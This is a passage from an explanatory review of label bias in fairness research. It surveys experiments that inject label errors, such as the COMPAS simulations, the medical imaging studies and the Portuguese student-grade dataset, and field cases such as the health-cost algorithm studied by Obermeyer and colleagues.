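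Favier and colleagues use such limits to test whether label bias could have produced a dataset from a population with equal base rates. In one of their invented datasets, 90 men and 90 women are each split evenly among bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees. The recorded shares of positives at those three levels are 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3 for men, and 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3 for women. Random mislabelling could explain the difference. But the true share of positives, assumed equal for both sexes, could be anything from one third to two thirds. Each value implies different rates of mislabelling, so someone who wanted to correct the cut-offs would not know which rates to use.

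In another of their datasets, the recorded shares of positive labels are 0, 3/4 and 1 for men and 0, 1/2 and 2/3 for women. Some men are certain to have a positive label and others a negative one, which rules out random mislabelling among men, so their true share of positives must be the recorded 5/7. Among women, the true share can be at most 15/37. Random label errors therefore can't reconcile these data with equal base rates.

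The same figures do fit a different assumption, that men and women with the same degree are equally likely to succeed. Favier and colleagues also call this "We're All Equal", but it differs from Friedler and colleagues' axiom because it allows the groups to hold different degrees. At each degree level, the share of women recorded as successful is exactly two-thirds of the share of men. This would happen if the record missed one in three successful women, but also if every label were correct and women with these degrees succeeded two-thirds as often as men.

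## Experiments that add known bias to clean data

The theorems about label bias assume unlimited data and random errors. To see how trained models behave, researchers deliberately add errors to a dataset. They start with labels they treat as correct and set aside some of the data as a test set. In the rest, they change labels in one group, for example by relabeling a quarter of its graduates as failures. Then they train a model on the altered data and score it on the test set, whose labels are unchanged. Because they know which labels they changed, they can compare the model with one trained on the original labels. They can also work out what an analyst with only the altered labels would have concluded.

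### Accuracy on two sets of labels

Most studies of fairness methods test a model on labels from the same source as its training labels. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) objected in *Unlocking Fairness* that researchers cite label bias as a reason to make models fair, then ignore it when measuring accuracy. Because real datasets rarely come with unbiased labels, Wick and colleagues simulated data modelled on COMPAS. Each simulated defendant had an unbiased label and an observed one, and a parameter controlled how often bias made the two differ.

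They then trained classifiers that differed only in how strongly they enforced equal selection rates. The fairer classifiers were less accurate on the observed labels, which is the usual trade-off, but more accurate on the unbiased labels.

The college's exam can reproduce this reversal. Take the earlier case in which scores average 0 for non-graduates and 2 for graduates in both groups, and the file lists 30% of group B's graduates as failures:

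| Rule learnt from the file | Error on the file's labels | Error on the true labels |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 20.2% | 17.1% |
| Demographic parity | 20.7% | 16.2% |

A college that checked only the file would conclude that the constraint lowers accuracy by half a point, when it actually raises it by almost a point. *ABCFair* (2024) reports the same reversal in school data with two real sets of labels.

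The result depends on Wick and colleagues' assumption, built into their simulator, that the unbiased label is statistically independent of group. This is a form of "we're all equal", and they accept that their conclusions may not apply where it is false. They argue that it does not make the result true by definition, since a classifier that decides at random also selects equal shares of each group but is useless. They are right, but the assumption still explains most of the result, because it means the constraint gives the learner a true fact about the groups that the labels contradict.

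Wick and colleagues also tested their own method, which adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is the squared difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities, calculated on unlabeled people. The method improved accuracy and fairness. Unlike the other fairness methods in the study, it also worked when the training set had selection bias, meaning that the way people were chosen created a false link between group and label.

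Favier and colleagues went back to this experiment to explain the pattern. Most methods fail under selection bias because even the right model selects the groups at unequal rates in a distorted sample. A penalty can still be right if it is calculated on unlabelled people from the whole population, since that sample isn't distorted. Reweighting fails under label bias instead, because extra weight can make up for missing people but can't correct wrong labels.

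Suppose 20% of each group has a positive true label, and the file records 30% of group B's positives as negatives. If the college reweights group B's data so that recorded positives again make up 20%, a person in group B with a 50% chance of a positive true label gets a score of about 45%. In Blum and Stangl's model, a shift of this size changed no decisions because nobody's chance was close to 50%.

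Reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), liked the paper's idea but found its experimental validation lacking. One reviewer complained that all the experiments used synthetic data and that the new method assumes the unlabelled data are fair. The meta-review still recommended acceptance.

### Equalized odds with limited data

Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, built software that lets a user add several kinds of bias to a dataset, apply a fairness method and compare the outcome with the clean data. They first used it to find out how much data equalized odds needs to recover the best classifier when some of group B's positives are missing, a recovery that Blum and Stangl's theorem guarantees.

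Their simulated population was 80% majority and 20% minority. Each person had three features, and each group had its own best classifier, which selected about half of the group. They then flipped 40% of all labels at random, deleted some of the minority's positives and trained a logistic regression with seven parameters under equalized odds. The score was *fidelity*, the share of test cases on which the trained model and the best classifier agree:

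| Training examples | Average fidelity with equalized odds |
|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% |
| 3,000 | 94.2% |
| 30,000 | 98.2% |

With 300 examples and 90% of the minority's positives deleted, the constrained model agreed with the best classifier on only about 64% of the minority. With 3,000 examples, an unconstrained model did better when 20% or fewer of those positives were deleted. The constraint therefore helps only when there is a lot of data or a lot of bias. Label noise probably explains part of this, since each label has a 40% chance of being wrong. A dataset with cleaner labels should need fewer examples.

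Unequal base rates did more damage than small samples. When the best classifier selected 80% of the majority and 50% of the minority, fidelity in the minority fell to 42%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The best classifier violates equalized odds when base rates differ, so a learner that strictly enforces equalized odds would not find it even with more data.

To test label noise, Akpinar and colleagues kept the noise rate at 40% in the majority and varied it from 0 to 45% in the minority. They used 30,000 training examples and again imposed equalized odds. Fidelity in the minority fell as the two noise rates moved apart, and did so again when they varied the noise only among the minority's positives.

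Blum and Stangl's theorem also requires equal inherent error, a condition this test does not meet. If the minority's labels contain no noise, equalized odds lowers that group to the 60% possible for the majority. If a model satisfied the constraint exactly, its predictions would therefore differ from the best classifier's for 40% of the minority. The minority had the cleaner labels over most of the range in this test, so the experiment mainly shows a fairness constraint passing on the effects of one group's bad labels to a group with better ones.

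In a separate test, Akpinar and colleagues left the labels unchanged and replaced one of the minority's three features with 0 for a growing share of the group. Fidelity stayed above 95% for most of the shares tested and dropped to 63.5% only when the feature was 0 for the whole group.

Both figures come largely from the set-up, so they are weak evidence that equalized odds copes well with bad features. In the minority's true rule, the damaged feature has a weight of 0.5, and the other two have weights of −0.2 and 0.1. A model using only those two features could match the full rule for at most 63.4% of the group, so the model that scored 63.5% did about as well as was possible with them.

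The scores at lower levels of damage are instead high because nobody in the test set was missing the feature, and a model can learn the feature's weight from the training examples in which it is intact. A real college would also have to decide about new applicants who lack the feature. If half of the new minority applicants lacked it, fidelity in that group could not exceed about 82% under any constraint.

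### Wrong labels and missing people

A common explanation for unfair models is that the training data contain too few members of some group. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon and colleagues compared this problem with label bias on seven datasets. They trained ordinary models with no fairness method, ten times for each setting. In one series, they removed a growing share of the disadvantaged group from the training data, up to the whole group. In the other, they changed a growing share of the group's positive labels to negative, up to all of them.

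The table gives some of the resulting gaps in true positive rates, in percentage points, measured on untouched test labels. The second column shows subgroup separability, or how well a model can predict a person's group from the other features. The measure is AUC, the probability that the model scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

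| Dataset and groups | AUC for group | No damage | 20% of positives mislabelled | All positives mislabelled | Whole group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays, by sex | 0.998 | 1 | 9 | 48 | 6 |
| Adult income data, by sex | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 55 | 21 |
| Fitzpatrick17k skin images, by skin type | 0.89 | 9 | 16 | 28 | 11 |
| COMPAS, by race | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | 15 | 16 |
| Folktables employment data, by race | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 5 |

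In the NIH data, the true positive rate for women fell from 44% to 3% when all their positive labels were wrong, but only to 39% when the training data contained no women. The first treatment is more severe, because a model trained on data that list every woman as healthy learns to classify women as healthy, whereas a model trained without women's X-rays applies what it learnt from men's. Comparing smaller changes is fairer, and label bias still does more harm. Removing 20% of the women from the NIH data produced a gap of 4 points, while mislabelling 20% of their positives produced a gap of 9 points.

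Higher rates of mislabelling have such a strong effect partly because of the 0.5 cut-off for predicting "positive". Once more than half of a group's positives are mislabelled at random, nobody in the group has more than a 0.5 probability of being recorded as positive, so a model that has learnt these probabilities exactly predicts "negative" for the whole group. In the Adult dataset, women's true positive rate was 53% with the original labels, 40% with a fifth of their positives mislabelled and 7% with four-fifths mislabelled.

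Leaving people out of the training data did little harm in these datasets because what a model learnt from one group mostly applied to the other. But in Akpinar and colleagues' simulation, the two groups followed different rules, and fidelity in the minority fell to 69% when 99% of its members were missing from the training data.

Ceccon and colleagues go further and argue that when even 20% of a group's positives have wrong labels, it may be better to leave the group out of training altogether. Leaving it out narrowed the gap in six of their eight comparisons, but the change was larger than its standard deviation in only one of those six, the comparison by marital status in Adult. They also warn against using their results as an excuse for not trying to include such groups. When good data on a group are scarce, they recommend using those data to test models before using them for training.

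On COMPAS, where a positive label means no reoffending, the true positive rate fell from 68% to 7% for Black defendants and from 85% to 22% for white defendants, whose labels had not been changed. The gap between the groups narrowed from 17 to 15 percentage points, which makes COMPAS look like the least affected dataset in the table. With a support vector classifier, another standard type of model, the rate was zero in both groups, so the model satisfied equal opportunity but was useless because it identified none of the defendants labeled as not reoffending.

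### When a model cannot tell the groups apart

White defendants suffered from errors in Black defendants' labels because the features in COMPAS reveal little about race. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, worked out the general mechanism for models that look for disease in medical images. For any image, the probability of a recorded diagnosis is an average over the groups:

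P(recorded disease | image) = Σ P(recorded disease | image, group) × P(group | image)

The sum runs over the groups. If an image reveals the patient's group, one of the weights P(group | image) is close to 1, and the model can learn a separate mapping from images to labels for each group. If the image reveals nothing about the group, the weights are the groups' shares of the population, and the model applies the same average of these mappings to everyone.

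Suppose an image has a true disease probability of 0.6, and doctors have missed a quarter of the cases in group B but none in group A. The recorded probability is then 0.6 in group A and 0.45 in group B. With a cut-off of 0.5, there are three possible outcomes:

| Can the model tell the groups apart? | Group B's share of patients | Score in A / B | Who gets a missed diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|---|
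| Yes | Any | 0.60 / 0.45 | Group B |
| No | 20% | 0.57 / 0.57 | Nobody |
| No | 80% | 0.48 / 0.48 | Both groups |

In the second row, group B benefits from the other group's correct labels. In the third row, wrong labels are common enough to harm both groups equally, so a fairness measure that compares the groups will not show the harm.

Jones and colleagues tested the effects of label bias on five image datasets covering skin, the back of the eye and the chest. They split the patients by age, sex, race or skin type, which gave eleven combinations of dataset and group. The AUC for predicting a patient's group from the image ranged from 0.64, for sex from eye images, to 0.99, for sex from chest X-rays. They relabelled a random 25% of one group's positives as negative, trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and compared the models' accuracy on the original test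 labels.

Where the separability of the groups, measured by AUC, was below 0.9, neither group lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as separability rose, and the other group was mostly unharmed. The exception was one of the chest X-ray datasets split by sex, where the correctly labelled group also lost accuracy. Jones and colleagues think this happened because a model that learns the sexes separately has fewer examples of each.

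They also checked whether the models used information about patients' group. They froze each trained disease model and retrained only its last layer to predict group. Among models trained on damaged labels, these predictions were more accurate when the images revealed more about group. Models trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship. Wrong labels in one group make group membership useful for predicting the label, so a model can reduce its training error by learning it.

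The results fit the theory, but the kind of image or the size of the dataset could account for some of the difference. All six combinations with an AUC above 0.9 are chest X-rays, and all five below it are images of skin or eyes. A small dataset also makes it harder for any loss to reach significance. Ceccon and colleagues avoided this problem by varying separability within each dataset. They removed the features most closely related to group membership from Adult and Folktables one at a time, and the harm from mislabelling shrank as the AUC fell.

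### Group size and the choice of cut-off

In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) varied both separability and group size on the same set of about 192,000 mammograms. They trained models to tell high breast density from low, counting C and D on radiologists' A-to-D scale as high. They grouped the images by the manufacturer of the machine that took them, which a model could identify perfectly (AUC of 1.00). For comparison, they also split the images at random into three equal groups, which no model can tell apart.

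In one group at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients with density C as low. They left D alone because a radiologist is more likely to confuse C with B. After training, they set a single cut-off for all images, at the point where the model wrongly flagged 10% of the low-density images in a validation set. They did this once with the original validation labels and once with labels damaged in the same way as the training data. The table shows the true positive rate in the mislabelled group:

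| Mislabelled group | Share of images | No damage | Cut-off from clean labels | Cut-off from damaged labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random third | 33% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |

Damage to the random third affected all three random groups almost equally, as the theory predicts. No group's rate fell by as much as one percentage point when the validation labels were clean, but each fell to about 83% when they were damaged.

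The small, recognisable groups did badly either way. When the Fujifilm labels were wrong, the model gave Fujifilm images lower scores, but the cut-off did not change because it depended almost entirely on Hologic images. The false positive rate for Fujifilm also fell, from 6.9% to 1.3%. This suggests that scores had fallen across the group and that a lower cut-off for Fujifilm images would have recovered some of the missed cases.

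Hologic's results depended much more on the validation labels. With clean labels, the cut-off moved down along with the scores and the group's true positive rate fell by less than two points, but with damaged labels the rate fell to 51.8%. After 30% of Hologic's C images are relabelled, about 19% of the images recorded as low-density are really high-density. A cut-off that flags only 10% of the recorded low-density images must therefore miss nearly half of the mislabelled ones, even if it flags no images that are really low-density. The model can't distinguish the mislabelled images from correctly labelled ones of the same density, so it misses a similar share of both. The college faced the same problem when it had to reject most of group B's graduates to lower the group's recorded false positive rate.

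A small set of clean validation labels thus helped the largest group a great deal, even though the training labels were just as bad. It helped Fujifilm and GE much less, because they shared a cut-off with Hologic. Stanley and colleagues tested only one level of damage in one direction, and groups of machines may differ from groups of people in important ways.

### Measuring the gap with corrupted labels

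Damaged labels can mislead an audit as well as the choice of a cut-off. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) studied models that mark which pixels of an image belong to an object. Their labels are *masks*, outlines that an annotator has filled in. An annotator who has trouble seeing the edge of a lesion on dark skin may draw the outline too tightly or too loosely, so label bias can affect a label's shape without changing its category.

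They used CelebAMask-HQ, a set of 30,000 face images with masks. They left the men's masks alone and shrank the masks of a chosen share of the women. The models' score was the area shared by the predicted and labelled regions, divided by the area that either one covers. The gap is the men's average score minus the women's, in percentage points:

| Share of women's masks shrunk | Gap measured on the observed masks | Gap measured on the original masks |
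|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 | 5.5 |
| 75% | 10.0 | 17.0 |

An auditor with only the observed masks would have reported that the model was becoming fairer, even though the true gap had tripled. Parikh and colleagues call this the "biased ruler effect". The likely reason is that at 50%, intact and shrunken masks are equally common for women, and the model can't match both. At 75%, most of women's masks are shrunken, so the model learns to draw women's regions too small, and its outlines agree with more of the labels.

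The observed gap was about twice the true one at the first level of damage and little more than half of it at the second, so no fixed correction would repair the measurement. Enlarging masks instead of shrinking them also distorted it. With half of the women's masks enlarged, the observed gap was 8.3 points and the true gap only 1.7. (The paper says that shrinking masks at this level makes the observed gap too small, but its own figures of 11.4 and 5.5 show the opposite.)

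Fairness constraints didn't help with the shrunken masks. When half the masks were shrunk, the true gap was 5.5 points for an ordinary model and 5.6 to 5.8 points for models trained with demographic parity, equalized odds or both. On images of skin lesions, the same constraints narrowed the gap between lighter and darker skin from about 20 points to 13 or 14, but average overlap fell by about two points.

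A method that treats the damage as a difference in drawing style did better. Parikh and colleagues gave the model each image's group during training, and ignored the edges of the masks in the group with suspect labels. When they used the model, they processed every image as if it came from the group with the better masks. The true gap fell to 0.5 points with half of the women's masks shrunk, and from 21 to about 9 points with all of them shrunk. This works only if someone knows which group has the better masks. When the program instead chose the group that the model fit more easily, the gaps were 4.2 and 16.1 points.

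In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) explain why a test set with the same bias as the training data is a poor way to evaluate a popular family of fairness methods, which remove group information from a model's internal representation of an image. They prove that if the training and test data have the same distribution, a method can't both remove group information that an ordinary model would have used and keep everything useful for predicting the test labels. In such a test, the method can at best match ordinary training, even if it would do better on clean labels. This may be why large benchmarks have found no consistent benefit from these methods.

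### Searching for the damage without clean labels

Because researchers know where they put the errors, they can also test tools that look for errors in the labels alone. Parikh and colleagues trained models on parts of the data and used them to predict the masks in the remaining parts. They counted the pixels where a confident prediction contradicted the label. For men, these pixels stayed at around 3% of the marked area. For women, they rose from 3.1% with no masks shrunk to 9.3% with a quarter shrunk and 15.0% with half shrunk. The tool also correctly indicated that the women's masks were too small.

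The signal weakened when all the women's masks were damaged, because the models had learnt the error and their predictions no longer differed from the labels. The tool therefore works best for errors that affect only some of a group's labels, and it may miss errors that affect all of them.

It also can't separate bad labels from hard images. In the skin lesion collection, the disagreement rate was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin before anyone added damage. Annotators may have drawn worse outlines on darker skin, or the lesions' edges may be harder for a model to find there.

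Ceccon and colleagues tried a simpler check, which measures how well a model ranks positives above negatives, both within each group and between one group's positives and the other's negatives. In most datasets the disadvantaged group's results got worse as the researchers mislabelled more of its positives, although the change in COMPAS was barely visible. The check is related to the Chernoff Difference and has the same ambiguity. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell bad data from real differences between groups.

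### How clean the clean labels are

Every experiment on real data takes its "clean" labels from an existing dataset, and those labels may already contain errors. Software extracted the disease labels in the NIH X-ray data from radiologists' reports. The label in COMPAS is recorded reoffending within two years, which leaves out undetected offences. Ceccon and colleagues say they use "unbiased" only to mean a random sample of the original dataset. Jones and colleagues accept that some of their datasets may already contain missed diagnoses, though they expect these to have a smaller effect than the errors they added.

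If the original labels are biased, the experiment measures only the effect of the additional errors. Suppose a hospital's records already miss 20% of the disease in group B, and a researcher relabels 25% of the recorded cases as healthy. The training labels now miss 40% of the true cases, but the comparison with the "clean" labels shows only the effect of going from 20% to 40%. The test also counts a model as wrong when it finds a case the hospital missed. For this reason, Akpinar and colleagues recommend synthetic data unless the user already understands the biases in a real dataset very well.

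Synthetic data solve that problem, but the errors are still artificial. In most of these experiments, the chance that a label is wrong depends only on the person's group and true label. The recovery theorems make the same assumption, so an experiment that agrees with them does not show what happens when the assumption is false. Real errors are probably more common in borderline cases, or among patients who rarely see a doctor. Two studies used somewhat more realistic errors. The mammography study mislabelled only density C, and when it mislabelled a patient, it changed all of that patient's images. The segmentation study damaged only the edges of masks.

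The researchers also choose how much bias to add. A 48-point gap in the NIH data results from labelling every sick woman as healthy, which no hospital does, so it isn't an estimate of the harm in any real system. Finding out how large real errors are, and whom they affect, requires comparing real annotators' labels with more accurate labels for the same people.

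## Tests on data with both a biased and a better label

To compare a biased label with a better one, researchers need both for the same people, but the decision that produces the biased label often prevents anyone from observing the better one. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Lenders and Calders (2022) wrote in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* that no realistic dataset with both labels was available, so researchers had simulated their own. Researchers who simulate data to test their own methods may add exactly the kind of error that those methods remove.

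Exams are an exception because students sit them regardless of how well anyone expects them to do. If people guess the results without seeing the exam papers, their guesses are a second set of labels that reflect any prejudices they have. Health records are another exception because they can include both the cost of a patient's care and how ill the patient was.

### How annotators produced the biased labels

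Lenders and Calders (2023), in *Real-life Performance of Fairness Interventions*, built a dataset with both a biased and a better label, and Lenders (2024), in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, describes it in full. It covers students at two Portuguese secondary schools in 2005 and 2006. The better label records whether a student scored at least 10 out of 20 in the last exam of a mathematics or Portuguese course. After removing everyone with a grade of 0, the researchers drew 428 entries for boys and 428 for girls. Some students may appear twice, once for each course.

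The annotators were 107 volunteers. Each saw profiles of four boys and four girls. Each profile listed a first name and eight facts, such as study time, absences and alcohol consumption. The volunteers ranked the eight students and predicted a grade for each.

Before this task, some annotators saw material meant to prime them against boys. One group saw three example students, two boys with grades of 5 and 10 and a girl with a grade of 17. Another group saw a graph of risk factors, in which more than six absences made boys about 15% more likely to fail and girls only about 4% more likely. A third group saw neither.

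The best evidence that the student's sex itself affected grades comes from an earlier pilot study. Its participants all graded the same eight profiles, but some saw them with the sexes swapped. Some profiles received lower grades when presented as boys than as girls, and in some cases priming widened the difference. The main study can't isolate the effect in this way, because each profile appeared only with the student's real sex and was judged by only one annotator.

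Lenders turned the annotators' answers into pass-or-fail labels in two ways. The first counts a predicted grade of at least 10 as a pass. The second uses the ranking within each group of eight students, where the top two pass, the bottom two fail, and the middle four keep their real exam result. The table gives the figures for girls first and boys second.

| | Exam result | Predicted grade | Ranking |
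|---|---|---|---|
| Share labelled as passing | 84.3% / 80.8% | 87.6% / 72.7% | 75.7% / 57.9% |
| Students who passed but have a "fail" label | – | 11.6% / 22.8% | 15.0% / 30.3% |
| Students who failed but have a "pass" label | – | 83.6% / 53.7% | 25.4% / 8.5% |

The gap in pass rates between girls and boys is 3.5 points in the exam results, 15.0 in the predicted grades and 17.8 in the ranking labels. Both kinds of error, wrong passes and wrong fails, favour girls, whereas most simulations only change good labels to bad ones for the disadvantaged group. Lenders used the ranking labels in her tests because the predicted grades passed so many students who had failed the exam. This choice makes the data less realistic than they look, since half of the "biased" labels are copies of the exam results. Of the 856 labels, 183 are wrong.

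The errors also depend on the features, which violates an assumption of the recovery theorems for label bias. Students who studied for less than two hours make up 272 of the 856 entries but 94 of the 159 wrong "fail" labels. The annotators wrongly failed 36% of the boys and 32% of the girls in this group, compared with 16% of the boys and 8% of the girls among everyone else. Part of the gap between the sexes therefore arose because twice as many boys as girls reported so little study, and annotators overestimated how often such students fail.

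Lenders treats the exam results as fair because every student could take the exam, teachers usually mark to set criteria, and boys and girls passed at similar rates. The last reason holds only if boys and girls were equally good at the subject, since pass rates could also be similar if one sex was better and teachers marked it down. Lenders also acknowledges that some students may have had private lessons that others could not afford. The results are a good label for who passed but only a proxy for what students were able to learn.

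### Fairness methods scored on both labels

Lenders trained models on the ranking labels and scored them on held-out students, once with the ranking labels and once with the exam results. She tested four fairness methods:

- *Massaging* changes some labels before training, from "fail" to "pass" for boys and from "pass" to "fail" for girls, until the pass rates match.
- *Situation testing* compares each student with the most similar boys and the most similar girls, and corrects the label if the two sets fared differently.
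- *Exponentiated gradient reduction* retrains a model repeatedly, changing how much each mistake counts, until it meets a fairness constraint.
- *Meta fair learning* builds a classifier that is as accurate as possible under a fairness constraint.

The last two aimed for demographic parity. On the ranking labels, massaging and the reduction method looked successful because they narrowed the gap between boys and girls with little loss of accuracy. On the exam results they also narrowed the gap, but Lenders reports that they were less accurate than a model with no fairness method. She calls this "window dressing" because they passed the right number of boys but often chose the wrong ones. She also writes that the model with no fairness method did worst on both accuracy and fairness, which can't be true of every comparison. Situation testing did well when she combined it with logistic regression,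 and meta fair learning was acceptably accurate but left a large gap.

The counts suggest why demographic parity might not help. A model can equalize pass rates by passing more boys or by failing more girls, and the two have very different effects here. The ranking labels pass 324 girls and 248 boys. Of the 180 boys they fail, 105 actually passed the exam, so changing 76 of those labels to "pass" at random would equalize the rates and reduce the number of wrong labels from 183 to about 170. Changing 38 boys to "pass" and 38 girls to "fail" at random would also equalize the rates, but it would raise the number of wrong labels to about 211, because 95% of the girls labeled "pass" actually passed. Massaging changes the labels of borderline students rather than random ones, so it should add fewer wrong labels than this.

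The second test of fairness methods on these data, *ABCFair*, had a more encouraging result. It covers ten methods and seven fairness criteria, including demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal false positive rates. For the student data, the paper plots seven of the methods under demographic parity. Three alter the training data, three add a penalty for unfairness during training, and one sets separate cut-offs for each group after training. The researchers applied each method at several strengths to a small neural network trained on the annotators' labels, and averaged the results over five runs.

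They measured unfairness as the largest relative difference between a group's pass rate and the overall pass rate. A value of 0.10 means that some group passes 10% more or less often than students in general. The plots show values from 0 to about 0.15, and accuracy changes in opposite directions on the two sets of labels:

| Labels used for scoring | Plotted range of accuracy | As the groups' pass rates become more equal |
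|---|---|---|
| Annotators' labels | about 79% to 87% | Accuracy falls |
| Exam results | about 74% to 82% | Accuracy rises |

Each range covers about eight points, which is roughly the most any method could have lost on the first set of labels or gained on the second. The researchers also found that the methods with the best trade-off on the annotators' labels did worse on the exam results. This is plausible because a model that stays very accurate on the annotators' labels probably reproduces many of the annotators' mistakes. Choosing a method by its score on biased labels could therefore lead to one that performs among the worst on better labels.

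In both studies, scores on the biased labels poorly predicted scores on the exam results. The findings differ on whether demographic parity makes a model more accurate on the exam results, but the *ABCFair* plots include none of the four methods that Lenders tested, so the difference may come from how each method equalizes the pass rates.

The rise in accuracy is less impressive when compared with a rule that passes everybody. Because 707 of the 856 entries are passes, that rule is right 82.6% of the time on the exam results, which is about as accurate as anything in the *ABCFair* plots, and it satisfies demographic parity exactly. The annotators were also too pessimistic about both sexes under the ranking rule, since 52% of the girls and 58% of the boys with a "fail" label had passed. Any method that makes a model more lenient may therefore gain accuracy on the exam results, even if it has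 not learnt which boys the annotators misjudged. Neither study plots the rule that passes everybody. Balanced accuracy, which counts both classes equally, would be a better test because it would give that rule only 50%.

### Modelling how the labels went wrong

In *ProbLog4Fairness*, Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) describe how the labels became biased and train the model to allow for it, instead of imposing a fairness criterion. They write the description in ProbLog, a programming language for rules that hold with a given probability. For the student data, the program needs the rates of wrong "fail" and wrong "pass" labels for each sex. A neural network estimates each student's probability of really passing, and the program converts it into the probability of a "pass" label, using the linear formula that Favier and colleagues derived for random label errors. Training adjusts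 the network so that the converted probabilities match the annotators' labels as closely as possible. The researchers then discard the program and use the network's own estimates for predictions. With the error rates in the ranking labels, a student with an even chance of passing the exam has a 39% chance of a "pass" label if he is a boy and a 55% chance if she is a girl. If a model trained directly on those labels predicts a 45% chance of a "pass" label, that therefore suggests a likely pass for a boy and a likely fail for a girl.

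Adriaensen and colleagues compared their method with massaging, with using a separate cut-off for each sex, and with leaving the student's sex out of the model's inputs. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted passes that are correct with the share of real passes that the model predicts. On the exam results, their method had a higher F1 score than the other three, and its gap between boys and girls was close to the real one. On the annotators' labels, the other methods appeared better. The results were similar when they measured fairness by equalized odds.

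The method fell further short of a model trained directly on the exam results than it had on simulated data, where it almost matched such a model. Adriaensen and colleagues think the student labels contain other biases that their program leaves out. Their F1 plot for the exam results runs from about 0.80 to 0.90, and the rule that passes everybody would score about 0.90, so F1 also rewards leniency.

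The comparison with the other methods isn't quite even, because Adriaensen and colleagues estimated the error rates from the exam results, which the other methods didn't have. The program can't learn both the error rates and the classifier from biased labels alone, since several combinations fit those labels equally well.

A modest number of good labels may be enough, however. Tests on simulated data showed that small errors in the rates do little harm. To estimate a rate to within ε with confidence γ, the number of people needed is at least

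n = ln(2/(1 − γ)) / 2ε²

To estimate how often annotators fail boys who passed the exam, with a margin of error of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, a researcher would need the exam results of about 184 passing boys. A margin of 5 points would require four times as many.

In the student dataset, 346 boys passed, but only 82 boys and 67 girls failed. By the same formula, the margins for the rates at which failing students get a "pass" label are about 15 points for boys and 17 for girls, even when every exam result is used. This may explain why the method did better when Adriaensen and colleagues simplified the program. One version assumed that no failing student gets a "pass" label, and another assumed that all the girls' labels are correct. Both assumptions are false, but both improved the F1 score, and the first also brought the gap between the sexes closer to the real one.

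Adriaensen and colleagues tested the method on a second dataset, CelebA, which contains photographs of celebrities labelled for 40 attributes. Other researchers had found that annotators often disagreed about these labels, and had published a cleaned version of one, "mouth slightly open". A model trained on the original labels had an F1 score of about 0.86 on the cleaned ones, compared with 0.95 for a model trained on the cleaned labels.

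The errors were related to whether the person was smiling or had high cheekbones and whether the picture was blurry. A program that accounted for only one of these attributes raised the score to between 0.88 and 0.90, and one that accounted for all three raised it to 0.92, about two-thirds of the possible improvement. As the researchers say, fairness is a minor concern for a label like this, but the result may be relevant to the student data. In that test, the program let the error rates depend on sex but not on study time, which was also strongly related to the annotators' mistakes.

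## Field evidence of labels that mismeasure one group

Researchers assembled the student dataset for experiments, and no one used its biased labels to make decisions about people. Hospitals, courts and technology companies also use proxies as labels. Researchers have compared four of these proxies (health costs, arrests, X-ray grades and ratings of offensive language) with a second measurement of the same people or events.

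### Health costs in place of health needs

American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to pick the patients. By industry estimates, these algorithms score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, obtained one widely used algorithm's scores for patients at a large academic hospital, along with its inputs and the outcome it predicts.

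The construct is need for care, but the label is a patient's total medical cost over a year, which the algorithm predicts from the previous year's insurance claims. It does not use race as an input. At this hospital, a score above the 97th percentile automatically qualified a patient for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

The hospital's records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients included diagnoses and laboratory results as well as costs, so Obermeyer and colleagues could check the same scores against both cost and illness:

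| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Yearly cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The scores are well calibrated for cost, but at the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. They also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia than white patients with the same score.

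Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, though more emergency care and dialysis. Everyone in the sample was insured, so the likely causes are barriers other than insurance, such as transport, work and childcare, and the relationship between Black patients and their doctors. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore understate how ill Black patients are.

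None of the usual fairness criteria would have fixed this if applied to the cost label. The scores already came close to sufficiency for cost, so enforcing it would have changed little. Equal opportunity would have compared only patients who later had high costs, which leaves out anyone who was very ill but got little treatment.

Demographic parity would have made Black patients worse off. They made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, so the algorithm selected about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients. Equalizing these rates would have excluded about a third of the Black patients who qualified, even though Black patients as a group were sicker than their scores indicated.

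To estimate how many more Black patients should have qualified, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Sick white patients below the cut-off never got a place in this exchange, so a programme that took the sickest patients would probably have a lower Black share.

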